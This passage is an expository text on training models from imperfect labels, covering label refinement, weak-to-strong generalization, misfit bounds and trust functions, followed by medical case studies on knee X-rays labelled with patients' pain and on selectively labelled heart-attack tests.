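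Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, ran into this dilemma when they used small language models as fallible raters. With unreliable demonstrations and unreliable comparisons, DPO brought little or no improvement, and sometimes made the model worse. It did help when the comparisons were reliable. Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses comparisons to decide which demonstrations to replace:

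1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers for the half it has not seen. On its own half it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had memorised.
3. Ask raters to choose between the old answer and the new one.
4. Replace the old answers that lost, up to a limit of 10% or 15% of the whole set per round, starting with the choices the raters were surest of.
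5. Train a new model from scratch on the revised set, and repeat.

A trained model is often more accurate than its demonstrations, and the method relies on this. Suppose the new answer is right and the old one wrong for 30% of examples, and the reverse for 10%. Raters who pick the right answer 60% of the time would correct 18% of the examples and spoil 4% (ignoring the limit per round). But if new and old answers were equally good on average, raters would have to choose correctly more than half of the time to improve the demonstrations, and raters who prefer the wrong answer 56% of the time would slowly make them worse. The comparisons are still necessary, because performance fell when Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without asking raters.

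In the tests with small models as raters, label refinement did better than DPO in all four settings, which covered mathematics, database code and safe responses to instructions. Ye and colleagues then repeated the test with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations for everyday instructions, and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. Each method was used to train a 70-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 comparisons in each of two rounds. One worker, asked to explain a "random forest", a machine-learning method, described an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker chose the model's correct explanation to replace it.

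Label refinement improved the model in both rounds and finished slightly ahead of DPO, which improved quickly and then levelled off with a small c, and improved slowly with a large one. All the scores lay between roughly 40% and 50%, where a score is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to a set of reference answers. This measure may favour label refinement, which replaces people's short answers with a language model's longer ones, if GPT-4o prefers that style.

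The human study was also an easy test of the comparisons. Its results most resembled those of the simulation with poor demonstrations and reliable comparisons, so the workers apparently had little trouble choosing between answers, even in under a minute. Ye and colleagues did not try label refinement on raters who approve most of the wrong answers they see, like the participants who judged the trained models' answers about passages.

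## Weak models as stand-ins for human teachers

Label refinement relies on a trained model becoming more accurate than the answers it learned from. To find out how far this can go, researchers would need a subject that the model knows much better than its human teachers, and correct answers to grade it with, which those teachers could not supply. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by using a small language model in place of the people. OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), calls the design "a simple analogy" for people supervising AI systems much smarter than themselves.

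### A small model teaches a large one

The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels for a task, and measure its accuracy.
2. Have the teacher label new examples, and train a much larger model, the student, on those labels with all their mistakes.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could have done with perfect teaching.

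Burns and colleagues speak of *weak-to-strong generalization* when the student outperforms its teacher. They measure it by the *performance gap recovered*:

**performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)**

If the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 points of the 20-point gap, or 60%. A student that copies its teacher perfectly gets the same score as the teacher and recovers none of the gap.

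All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took roughly ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every combination, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | Gap recovered by training on the teacher's labels | Best improvement found |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, ethics and common sense | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence term: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest student |
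| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near 0% with the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more when teacher and student were close in size | Teaching in stages, through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling (predict which chatbot answer people preferred) | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers: 10 to 20 points more |

Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from the teacher's label. An added *confidence term* rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even if that answer contradicts the label. Students trained with this term copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but it made small students slightly worse and helped little when teacher and student were similar in size.

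The weak result for reward modelling is discouraging, since reward models are what companies usually train on human judgements. Even full recovery would mean less there than in chess, because the reference labels were people's choices between answers. A student at the ceiling would predict those choices as well as it can, including any errors the raters share.

### Why people's errors may be easier to copy

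Burns and colleagues warn that their students may have had an unrealistically easy time ignoring their teachers' mistakes. Pretraining on human writing makes a large language model very good at predicting what people will say. If people then train it on their judgements, it can learn to predict those judgements, mistakes included, instead of giving its own best answer. GPT-4's pretraining, by contrast, did not teach it to predict the mistakes of a much smaller model.

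The measurements fit this concern. Larger students agreed with the teacher's wrong labels less often than smaller students, although they had more capacity to memorise those labels. In tests with artificial errors, students outperformed their teachers by more when the errors were harder to imitate. A human habit such as preferring long answers is probably easy to imitate, because it follows a simple rule and the model has seen it many times.

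The confidence term might not help with such errors. It reinforces the student's existing predictions, which is useful if they are more accurate than the teacher's labels. But if the student picked up a common misconception from the same kind of text that misled its human teachers, the term would reinforce the misconception.

The researchers also note that their students had probably read human answers to similar questions during pretraining, so the teacher's labels only had to draw out knowledge that people had already written down. A future model might know things that no one has written down, and poor labels might draw that knowledge out less well. As a partial answer, they had an old image classifier, AlexNet, teach a newer network that had learned from images without any labels. The student still clearly outperformed AlexNet. They suggest testing the analogy by having eight- or nine-year-old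 children teach the strongest models.

### Inherited and filtered errors

A student model can outperform its only teacher when it can't learn some of the teacher's errors. Suppose a teacher marks essays, giving too many points to long ones and too few to those with untidy handwriting. A model trained on the marks is given only the typed text, and computes each mark as a weighted sum of features such as length and vocabulary. It will learn the bonus for length, because length is one of its features, but it can't learn the penalty for handwriting. If handwriting is unrelated to the text, the penalties average out over many essays, as random label errors do.

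The first kind of error is *inherited* and the second is *filtered*. For a student that adds up fixed features and has unlimited data, the division is exact. The filtered part of the teacher's error has no correlation with anything the student can represent, so the mean squares of the two parts add up:

**teacher's squared error = inherited error + filtered error**

**student's squared error = inherited error + floor**

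The floor is the error the student would make even with correct labels, because it cannot represent the whole truth. In the essay example, the floor might come from diagrams that are not in the model's input. The student outperforms its teacher only if the error it filters out is larger than the floor. Most of Goldberg's equations outperformed their teachers because they filtered out more inconsistency than insight.

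Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this that needs no knowledge of the two parts. After training, one can measure the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, which they call the *misfit*. Then

**student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit**

If the length bonus contributes 1 to the teacher's squared error and the handwriting penalty contributes 4, the teacher's error is 5. With a floor of zero, the student has a misfit of 4 and an error of 1.

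The proof is geometric. Training finds the function closest to the teacher's labels among all those the student can represent. If that set also contains the true function and is convex (any blend of two functions in it is also in it), then the lines from the trained student to the teacher and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the squared distance from student to teacher plus the squared distance from student to truth.

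In their experiments, the gain matched the misfit closely. But a large misfit indicates a large gain only if the student can represent the truth. If the teacher is perfect and the student's error can't go below 2, the misfit is 2, yet the student is 2 units worse than its teacher because the teacher was right where the student failed to copy it.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the inequality to the error measures used in classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumptions that the student's set of functions is convex and contains the true function, but its inequality has an extra error term. This term disappears when the student's predictions match the average of all the teachers that could have produced such a student. In this theory,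 then, even a student with one teacher does best when its predictions are close to a pooled judgement.

The division into two parts also explains why a more capable student is not always better. A larger model can represent more of the truth, which lowers the floor, but it can also represent more of the teacher's mistakes. With unlimited labels and training, a student that can represent all of those mistakes would copy the teacher exactly and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues fear that models trained on human writing can represent human errors especially well. If so, these models would inherit more of a human teacher's error.

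### Equally accurate teachers, different students

If only inherited errors reach the student, a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its value. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows this with two sets of teachers, each with an average squared error of 5. The student has a floor of 2 and learns from one teacher at a time.

| | Teacher's error | Inherited | Filtered | Student's error |
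|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First set** | | | | |
| Teacher A | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Teacher B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| **Second set** | | | | |
| Teacher C | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Teacher D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Training a student lowers the average error from 5 to 3 in the first set and raises it from 5 to 6 in the second. In the first set, teacher A is less accurate than teacher B but produces the better student. This is because the student cannot represent teacher A's large mistakes, such as the handwriting penalty, but copies teacher B's small ones in full.

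Li and Cai constructed these cases to illustrate the point and do not claim that real teachers differ this much. In a simulated group of teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy is a misleading guide in practice. It is probably still a reasonable first guess at a teacher's value, but an expert who makes one kind of error systematically may be a worse teacher than a less accurate rater whose mistakes follow no pattern the model can detect.

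### Why some labels need checking

A company that can't rely on accuracy might hope to choose its teachers by studying their labels and the students they produce. Li and Cai prove that this can fail even with unlimited unlabelled data. Suppose every question has three unrelated features, u, z and v, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. Two teachers give these answers:

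- Teacher 1 answers 2u + z + v, so its student learns 2u + z.
- Teacher 2 answers −2u + z − v, so its student learns −2u + z.

In one possible world, the correct answer is u/2 + v. In another, it is −u/2 − v. The questions, the teachers' answers and the students are the same in both worlds, but the errors are not:

| Squared error | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
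| Student of teacher 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of teacher 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Student of an equal mixture | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Student of the best mixture | 2 | 2 |

In the first world, for example, teacher 1 is wrong by 1.5u + z, so its squared error is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Its student also misses the v in the correct answer, which adds 1. Using teacher 1's answers directly is therefore better than training a student on them in the first world, but worse in the second. The best mixture also changes, from five parts teacher 1 and three parts teacher 2 to the reverse. No analysis of the unlabelled data can distinguish the two worlds.

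Mixing the teachers equally loses only 0.25 here compared with the best mixture, so not knowing how good each teacher is does not always do much harm. But choosing a single teacher, or deciding whether a student would improve on that teacher, requires some checked labels.

Checking a fairly small number of labels can be enough to decide whether a student would outperform its teacher. Li and Cai simulated such decisions and counted how many randomly chosen questions had to be checked to get all of them right nine times out of ten. When every decision depended on the same unknown fact, 100 to 110 checked labels were enough for anything from 2 to 256 decisions. When each depended on a separate unknown fact, the number rose from 175 for 2 decisions to 749 for 256. Closer decisions need more labels, because detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many.

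When checked labels are used to choose how much weight each teacher gets, the extra error depends on the number of independent ways in which the teachers' students differ, not on the size of the student model. With nine teachers, there are at most eight such differences. In a favourable case, 100 checked labels then leave an extra error of about 9% of the variance of the random errors in those labels. Knowing exactly how the teachers were trained would reduce the number of differences further, but nobody has that knowledge about human raters.

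Li and Cai tested only on artificial data. Their theory covers squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, such as a network in which only the last layer is trained. A chatbot with all its layers trained could need more or fewer checks.

### Teachers that resemble their students

Evidence from real language models supports the same conclusion. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked whether a student gains more from a teacher whose mistakes differ from its own. Their measure of similarity, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement, which here means the agreement expected from the two models' accuracy alone.

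Goel and colleagues paired each of four small teachers with each of three larger students, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. Students gained less when they were more similar to their teachers before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy. It weakened to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between teacher and student, which is still unlikely to be chance but leaves most of the variation unexplained. They note that they have not shown that similarity causes the smaller gains.

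On average, the students got 75.1% of questions right before training, and the teachers got 79.2%. After training on the teachers' labels, the students reached 82.5%, compared with 86.3% for students trained on correct labels. Training on the teachers' labels therefore recovered about 46% of the gap between 79.2% and 86.3%, close to the half that Burns and colleagues reported for language tasks.

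The gain had two sources. The student trained on the teacher's labels was right on 71.9% of the questions that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, so it was using knowledge of its own. It was also right on 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute these answers to knowledge taken from the teacher, although some may be due to ordinary variation between training runs. A student that combined both kinds of knowledge perfectly would reach 89.2% accuracy, so the usual ceiling is not really an upper limit.

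The same study compared 130 language models and found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, companies will gain less from training models on other models' labels. Human teachers may not provide the missing variety. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data also made mistakes more like people's.

### Correcting the teacher, then copying it

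A student's error also depends on when training stops. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes a student that first corrects its teacher's mistakes and later learns them. The experiment used artificial images from two classes. 40% of the images contained only an easy clue to the class, 30% only a hard one, and 30% both. The teacher was a simple network that could learn only the easy clue. It should therefore correctly classify the 70% of images with that clue and half of the rest, for a total of 85%. Its measured accuracy was 85.1%.

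The student, a more flexible network, learned the hard clue from images that contained both clues, which the teacher had labelled correctly because of the easy one. It could then correctly classify images that contained only the hard clue, even when the teacher had labelled them wrongly. A trainee might similarly learn from a doctor who knows only the obvious sign of a disease, by noticing a subtler sign that often appears with it.

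The outcome depended on the amount of data:

- With 75 training images, the student memorised the labels and ended up about as accurate as its teacher.
- With 2,000, it also fitted the labels but became more accurate than its teacher.
- With 20,000, it was nearly perfect early in training, while it still disagreed with many of the labels. As training continued, it learned the wrong labels too and its accuracy fell.

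The effect was much weaker on altered images of handwritten digits. Students trained on 1,000 images were 2.4 points more accurate than their teachers, while those trained on 2,500 were only 0.7 points more accurate. Accuracy varied by one to three points between runs, so the drop in the students' lead may be partly due to chance.

Burns and colleagues had seen the same pattern in reward modelling. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap in reward modelling and about 15 more on the language tasks. They needed correct labels to identify that moment. Using the teacher's labels instead gave only about a third of the benefit on the language tasks. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*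 (2025) also concludes from theory that students should avoid excessive training on weak labels. It adds that the student will do well only if the teacher is accurate and has realistic confidence in its answers.

More data for both models can increase the student's lead over its teacher. A *scaling law* describes how fast error falls as data grow. With ten times as many examples, an error proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, falls to 32% of its former value, and one proportional to 1/n falls to 10%. Earlier theory had found that a student could be more accurate than its teacher but not improve at a faster rate. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, study models that add up randomly chosen features and are penalized for large weights. They prove that the student's error can fall at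 a faster rate than the teacher's. In some cases the student's error falls at the best rate any method could achieve, while the teacher's does not approach zero however much data it gets.

The student can improve on the teacher's scaling law only if the teacher's settings were not already the best possible. For instance, a teacher with too weak a penalty will fit the random errors in its training labels, and a student with a better penalty can smooth them out. The theorem is therefore much less encouraging about teachers that use their data well but lack knowledge.

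### Learning when to trust the teacher

A different remedy is to remove wrong labels before the student sees them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network, called a *trust function*, to estimate whether each of the teacher's answers is correct. Its input is the teacher's internal activity at the end of the answer, not the answer's text, because this activity can contain signs of an error that do not appear in the text. They train the network on questions with known answers, apply it to different questions in the same format, and give the student only the most trusted labels.

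In general-knowledge tests, one teacher was right on 52.6% of questions, but 98% of the labels the trust function kept were correct. The table compares three of the students with copies trained on unfiltered labels and copies trained on the same number of correct labels.

| Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student before training | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
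| OLMo 2 13B, general knowledge | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3 14B, general knowledge | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, competition mathematics | 4.3% | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |

In eight general-knowledge comparisons, students trained on trusted labels did as well as those trained on correct labels, within the margin of error, in five and better in one. This is a much better result than Burns and colleagues got from unfiltered labels, but they measured recovery from the teacher's accuracy, whereas Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured it from the student's accuracy before training. For the OLMo student, unfiltered labels recovered 12% of the possible improvement and trusted labels 96%. By the older formula, the unfiltered labels would have recovered 83% of the gap, but the student would have scored 81% on the same formula without any training. The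 unfiltered labels raised its accuracy by less than one point. Some of the recovery that Burns and colleagues found on language tasks may likewise reflect what the student could already do, since they report that their largest models did about as well on many of these tasks with a few examples in the prompt as after full training.

Trust functions still need checked labels, but the labels can come from easier or better-studied questions than the ones that matter. For the mathematics students, the trust function learned from a standard collection of problems and then filtered answers to harder ones. Only 69% of the answers it kept were correct, but that was enough to help. Trust functions transferred poorly when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

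A company also cannot read a human rater's internal activity as it can a model's. The selection rules that would be easier to apply to people worked less well in the same tests. The OLMo student reached 75.1% accuracy when trained on the labels its teacher was most confident in and 76.7% when trained on those two teachers agreed on, compared with 80.9% when the trust function selected the labels.

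## Knee X-rays graded by doctors or by patients' pain

Filtering teachers' labels helps little when none of the teachers knows the answer, but sometimes someone else does. Doctors often use a radiologist's grade of the X-ray to judge how bad a damaged knee is, although only the patient knows how much it hurts. In a 2021 study in *Nature Medicine*, Emma Pierson and four colleagues trained a neural network on knee X-rays labelled with patients' own reports of their pain. Its predictions explained far more of the difference in pain between Black and other patients than the radiologists' grades did.

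### A grading scale from 1957

In knee osteoarthritis, the joint gradually breaks down. Radiologists grade its severity from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, looking for features such as bony spurs, hardened bone and a narrower gap between the bones. Kellgren and Lawrence published the scale in 1957, after studying rheumatism among coal miners in north-west England. Kellgren had found that observers disagreed widely about X-rays of hands, so the scale came with standard images for comparison.

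Radiologists still disagree when they grade knee X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning*, from 2026, cites studies in which reliability between raters ranged from 0.56 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. The paper nevertheless calls the scale the gold standard, and researchers keep training networks to reproduce its grades.

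The grades also predict pain poorly. Some people with a grade of 0 are in severe pain, and some with a grade of 4 feel none. Black Americans report more knee pain than white Americans with the same grade, and researchers had usually attributed the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress. The explanation affects treatment, because surgery can help only if the cause is in the knee.

### Training on pain instead of grades

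The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US government-funded project that X-rayed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Participants also answered questions about pain in each knee, and their answers gave each knee a score from 0 (worst pain) to 100 (no pain). Pierson and colleagues trained their network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 from another 1,295. About a sixth of the patients were Black.

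The network was trained mainly to predict the pain score from the X-ray. It also had to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists had noted, which steered it towards medically relevant parts of the image. The researchers then used the predicted pain as a new measure of severity. To compare the two measures fairly, they converted each grade into the pain score it best predicted.

Black patients in the test group scored 10.6 points worse than the others. To find out how much of this gap each severity measure explained, the researchers fitted the equation

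**pain score = a + b × severity + c × (1 if the patient is Black, otherwise 0)**

Here c is the gap that remains between patients whose knees look equally bad by that measure. It was 9.7 points with the radiologists' grade and 6.1 with the network's measure, so the grade explained about 9% of the original gap and the network's measure about 43%.

| Share explained by | Radiologists' grade | Network trained on pain |
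|---|---|---|
| Racial gap in pain | 9% (95% interval 3–16%) | 43% (33–56%) |
| Gap between lower and higher incomes | 16% | 32% |
| Gap by education | 8% | 30% |
| Variation in pain among all patients | 10% | 16% |

The difference could affect who gets an operation. In a simulation, the researchers counted a knee as potentially eligible for surgery if it was severely painful and severely damaged. Measuring damage with the network instead of the grade doubled the share of Black patients' knees that qualified, from 11% to 22%. The effect on real operations is speculative, since the researchers had no data on how surgeons decide.

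The network must have used something in the image besides the 19 features that radiologists had recorded, but the researchers could not say what. Those features accounted for 73% of the variation in its predictions, yet the predictions were just as closely related to pain after the researchers controlled for all 19.

One candidate is soft-tissue damage that shows up only indirectly on an X-ray. In 2026, *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference* examined 2,561 knees that had MRI scans and X-ray grades of 0 or 1. The scans showed cartilage damage in 31% of the knees. Given the X-rays of one damaged and one undamaged knee, a network would rank the damaged one higher about 73% of the time. So the grade misses some cartilage damage, but this damage may not explain the racial gap. In the part of Pierson and colleagues' data that included MRI scans, radiologists' readings of cartilage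 and other tissue explained only 2% of the gap, while the network explained 52%.

### Who is placed to know

A radiologist can correctly give a knee a grade of 1, but doctors make an error when they take that grade as a measure of how much painful damage the knee has. Everyone who follows the scale leaves out the same things, so they all share this error. More radiologists would help to settle whether a knee is a 1 or a 2, but they could not add anything that the scale ignores, and neither could a network that copies the grades. The researchers trained such a network as a technical check, and it reproduced the grades closely, so it would have reproduced their omissions too.

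A patient's answer is also a report, since no instrument measures pain. Patients have good and bad days, and a stoical person may give a better score than someone else with the same pain. But patients feel the pain themselves, and their mistakes don't come from a scale for reading X-rays. In The Science Writer's *A.I. Tool Narrows Pain Disparity for Black Patients with Knee Osteoarthritis*, Kelli Allen, a rheumatology professor who was not involved in the study, said that X-rays will never "map on perfectly with the pain experience", however doctors score them.

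The choice of rater depends on what the model is meant to predict. Patients, for example, would be the wrong people to ask whether a ligament is torn. In this study, the researchers changed both the rater and the question. They didn't ask radiologists to estimate pain from the images, so radiologists might also have noticed more if they weren't restricted to the grading scale.

So many networks learn from radiologists partly because their interpretations are easy to get. According to National Academies slides on the study, every hospital has X-rays stored with a radiologist's interpretation, while X-rays stored with a record of the patient's pain are much harder to find.

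### Noisy answers and causes outside the knee

Pain scores contain a lot of random error, but this largely averages out over thousands of X-rays, as the random label errors did for the handwritten digits. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those for whom the network predicted worse pain were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits.

Predictions for individual patients are much less impressive. Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, trained a similar network on the same collection of X-rays. The network explained 14% of the variation in pain, and its typical error was 15.7 points, compared with about 16.9 for always guessing the average. It was 96% accurate at detecting scores below 50, but only because such scores are rare. It found 4 of the 472 knees with such scores, and always predicting a score of 50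 or more would have been slightly more accurate.

Hill and colleagues stress that their network detected pain in 56% of the painful knees with a grade of 0, but they don't report how many painless knees with that grade it also flagged. At a similar threshold for pain, it wrongly flagged 39% of the less painful knees across all grades, so the 56% may be less impressive than it seems.

Causes outside the knee are a harder problem. If stress leaves no trace on an X-ray, its effect on pain averages out like random error. But X-rays can reveal a patient's weight and perhaps race, and a network that recognises either can predict pain without finding anything wrong with the joint. The inference in the National Academies slides, that pain predictable from an image of the knee is in the knee, therefore holds only if the network is using the joint itself.

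Pierson and colleagues tested this in several ways. A one-point difference in predicted pain went with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain. This fell only to 0.83 when they controlled for race, income and education, and was 0.77 with controls for body weight, age, clinic and other factors. They also retrained the network without any Black patients, so that it could not learn to associate signs of race with pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse sets. The researchers attribute the difference to what a network learns about knees from a diverse training set. Some of it could also come from those networks recognising race, although the other tests suggest that this was not the main source.

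Hill and two colleagues later showed how easily a network can learn to use irrelevant clues in these X-rays. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* describes how their networks "predicted" with surprising accuracy whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks used clues such as differences between X-ray machines and clinics, and when the researchers removed one clue, the networks used another.

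The best reply to this objection is a test on clinics the network had never seen. Pierson and colleagues trained the network on four of the project's five clinics and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each clinic. On average, it explained 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. Some of the original 43% may therefore have depended on local clues, but most of the network's advantage over the grade remained.

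All five clinics belonged to one project. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review of 33 studies that predict how the disease will develop, found that 97% had trained on that project's data and only 27% had tested their models on outside data. Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, instead used 33,138 knee images from Emory University, with pain scores from routine care. Their models were off by about 2 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and the errors were similar across racial groups. The paper does not report whether the predictions explained a racial gap in pain, so the main finding of the 2021 study still needs testing at other hospitals.

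### Heart attacks that doctors did not test for

Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who also worked on the knee study, had already compared doctors' judgements with a different kind of label in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019). The paper covers 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a leading American hospital, where doctors had to decide whether to test each patient for a heart attack, defined as a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. They ordered a test after 2.9% of visits. About one in seven tested patients then received a stent or bypass surgery, which counted as a positive result.

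Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained their model on test results, using up to 16,405 facts available about each patient at the start of the visit. A model trained on doctors' decisions would have learned to predict whom doctors test. On new patients, their model separated useful tests from wasteful ones. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% of tests were positive, compared with 55% in the highest tenth.

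On average, testing cost about $90,000 per year of life saved, which looked like good value. But the model identified 62% of tests as costing more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common limit for worthwhile care. Meanwhile, doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the highest-risk group.

The doctors' choices resembled those of a model that was too simple. The model that best predicted whom they tested used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224. Doctors also gave chest pain too much weight. Patients who complained of it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk. A model fitted to the doctors' decisions would have reproduced this error, as equations fitted to clinicians' judgements reproduced the clinicians' misplaced weights.

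### Results only for the patients doctors chose

The missed tests are harder to establish than the needless ones, because an untested patient has no test result. Researchers use the term *selective labels* when people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses bail, another common example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have missed a court date.

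As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, a model trained on such data answers a different question from the one its users ask. It estimates

**P(blockage | medical record, doctor ordered a test), not P(blockage | medical record)**

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but a doctor can see that 200 of them look pale and sweaty, which isn't in the record. Of these 200, 30% have a blockage, compared with 2% of the other 800. If the doctor tests only the 200, the model will learn that patients with this record have a 30% risk, when the true figure for the whole group is 7.6%. The model's estimate is 15 times too high for the untested patients, and it will wrongly suggest that the doctor missed hundreds of heart attacks.

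Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs of this in their own model. Its predictions implied 2,738 positive tests among the high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested, ten times the number of positive results in the test data. When they added the patients' ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), which doctors had seen but the main model had not used, predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients.

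They therefore used the model only to pick out patients whom doctors might have overlooked, and checked what happened to them. Guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of a serious heart problem or death within 30 days is at least 2%. Among untested patients in the two highest of ten risk groups, 8.3% had a serious heart problem or died within that time. The true rate may be higher, because the data included nonfatal heart problems only if they brought patients back to the same health system.

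Doctors should at least have given an ECG, which is cheap and harmless, to anyone they suspected of having a blockage, even if they thought the patient was too frail for treatment. Among high-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3% had a serious event, still more than twice the guideline threshold.

The strongest evidence came from differences between shifts. Some shifts tested more patients than others, and a patient's shift depended largely on when they arrived. Arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to the health of patients overall, but it reduced the highest-risk group's chance of dying within a year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. This comparison assumes that the shifts saw similar patients, and patients' recorded characteristics were mostly well balanced across shifts.

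The number of missed tests remains very uncertain. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's estimates range from 16% to almost 100% of the number of tests doctors already perform. The shifts also provide no evidence about patients whom no shift would have tested.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proposes that differences between decision-makers can help in other fields too. In the example above, suppose that a second doctor sees 1,000 similar patients and tests 600, including all 200 who look ill. This doctor finds 68 blockages, compared with the first doctor's 60, so the 400 additional tests found 8. This reveals the 2% risk among patients who look well. With the first doctor's results alone, the blockage rate in the whole group could be anything from 6% (if no untested patient has a blockage) to 86% (if every untested patient does).

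A hospital that lets the model choose whom to test can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies systems that determine which outcomes their developers will see. If a model wrongly rates some group of patients as safe, the hospital stops testing them, and developers get no results that could correct the mistake in the next model.

### When an observation is only another proxy

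Even a precise and complete record may measure the wrong thing. Mullainathan (2021) discusses algorithms that predict health-care costs as a proxy for illness. Black patients in the United States use less care than equally ill white patients, partly because they have worse access to it. If two equally ill patients will cost $10,000 and $8,000, an algorithm that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the second patient as healthier, and more billing records will only reinforce that ranking. The label therefore has the same effect as a shared error, even though nobody has misjudged anything.

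Knee surgery has the same weakness when used as a label. In the 2026 review, models that predicted surgery looked more accurate than those that predicted worsening joints or symptoms, but surgery also depends on access to care. In Pierson and colleagues' data, Black patients had more pain than others but about 22% lower odds of having had knee surgery. A network trained to predict surgery would therefore partly learn patients' access to care instead of their need for surgery.

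The heart-attack study has this problem too. It counted a stent or bypass as a "positive result", so the label depended on a cardiologist's decision as well as on the blockage. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer and Mullainathan acknowledge the difficulty by asking which recorded variable should count as a heart attack, such as a blood test for damaged heart muscle or a change in the ECG. The mortality results are especially valuable because recording a death depends much less on anyone's judgement.

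An observation is a better label than a report if it records the target itself, or if it differs from the target only in ways unrelated to the model's inputs. It also has to be available for the kind of case on which people will use the model. Selective labels are observations that exist for only some cases. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), they can still give a definite answer if every kind of case has some chance of being observed and if, among cases with the same record, nothing related to the outcome influenced which ones were observed. Doctors violate the second condition if they decide whom to test partly by whether a patient is sweating, and the record doesn't mention it. Researchers can then often calculate only a range of possible answers.

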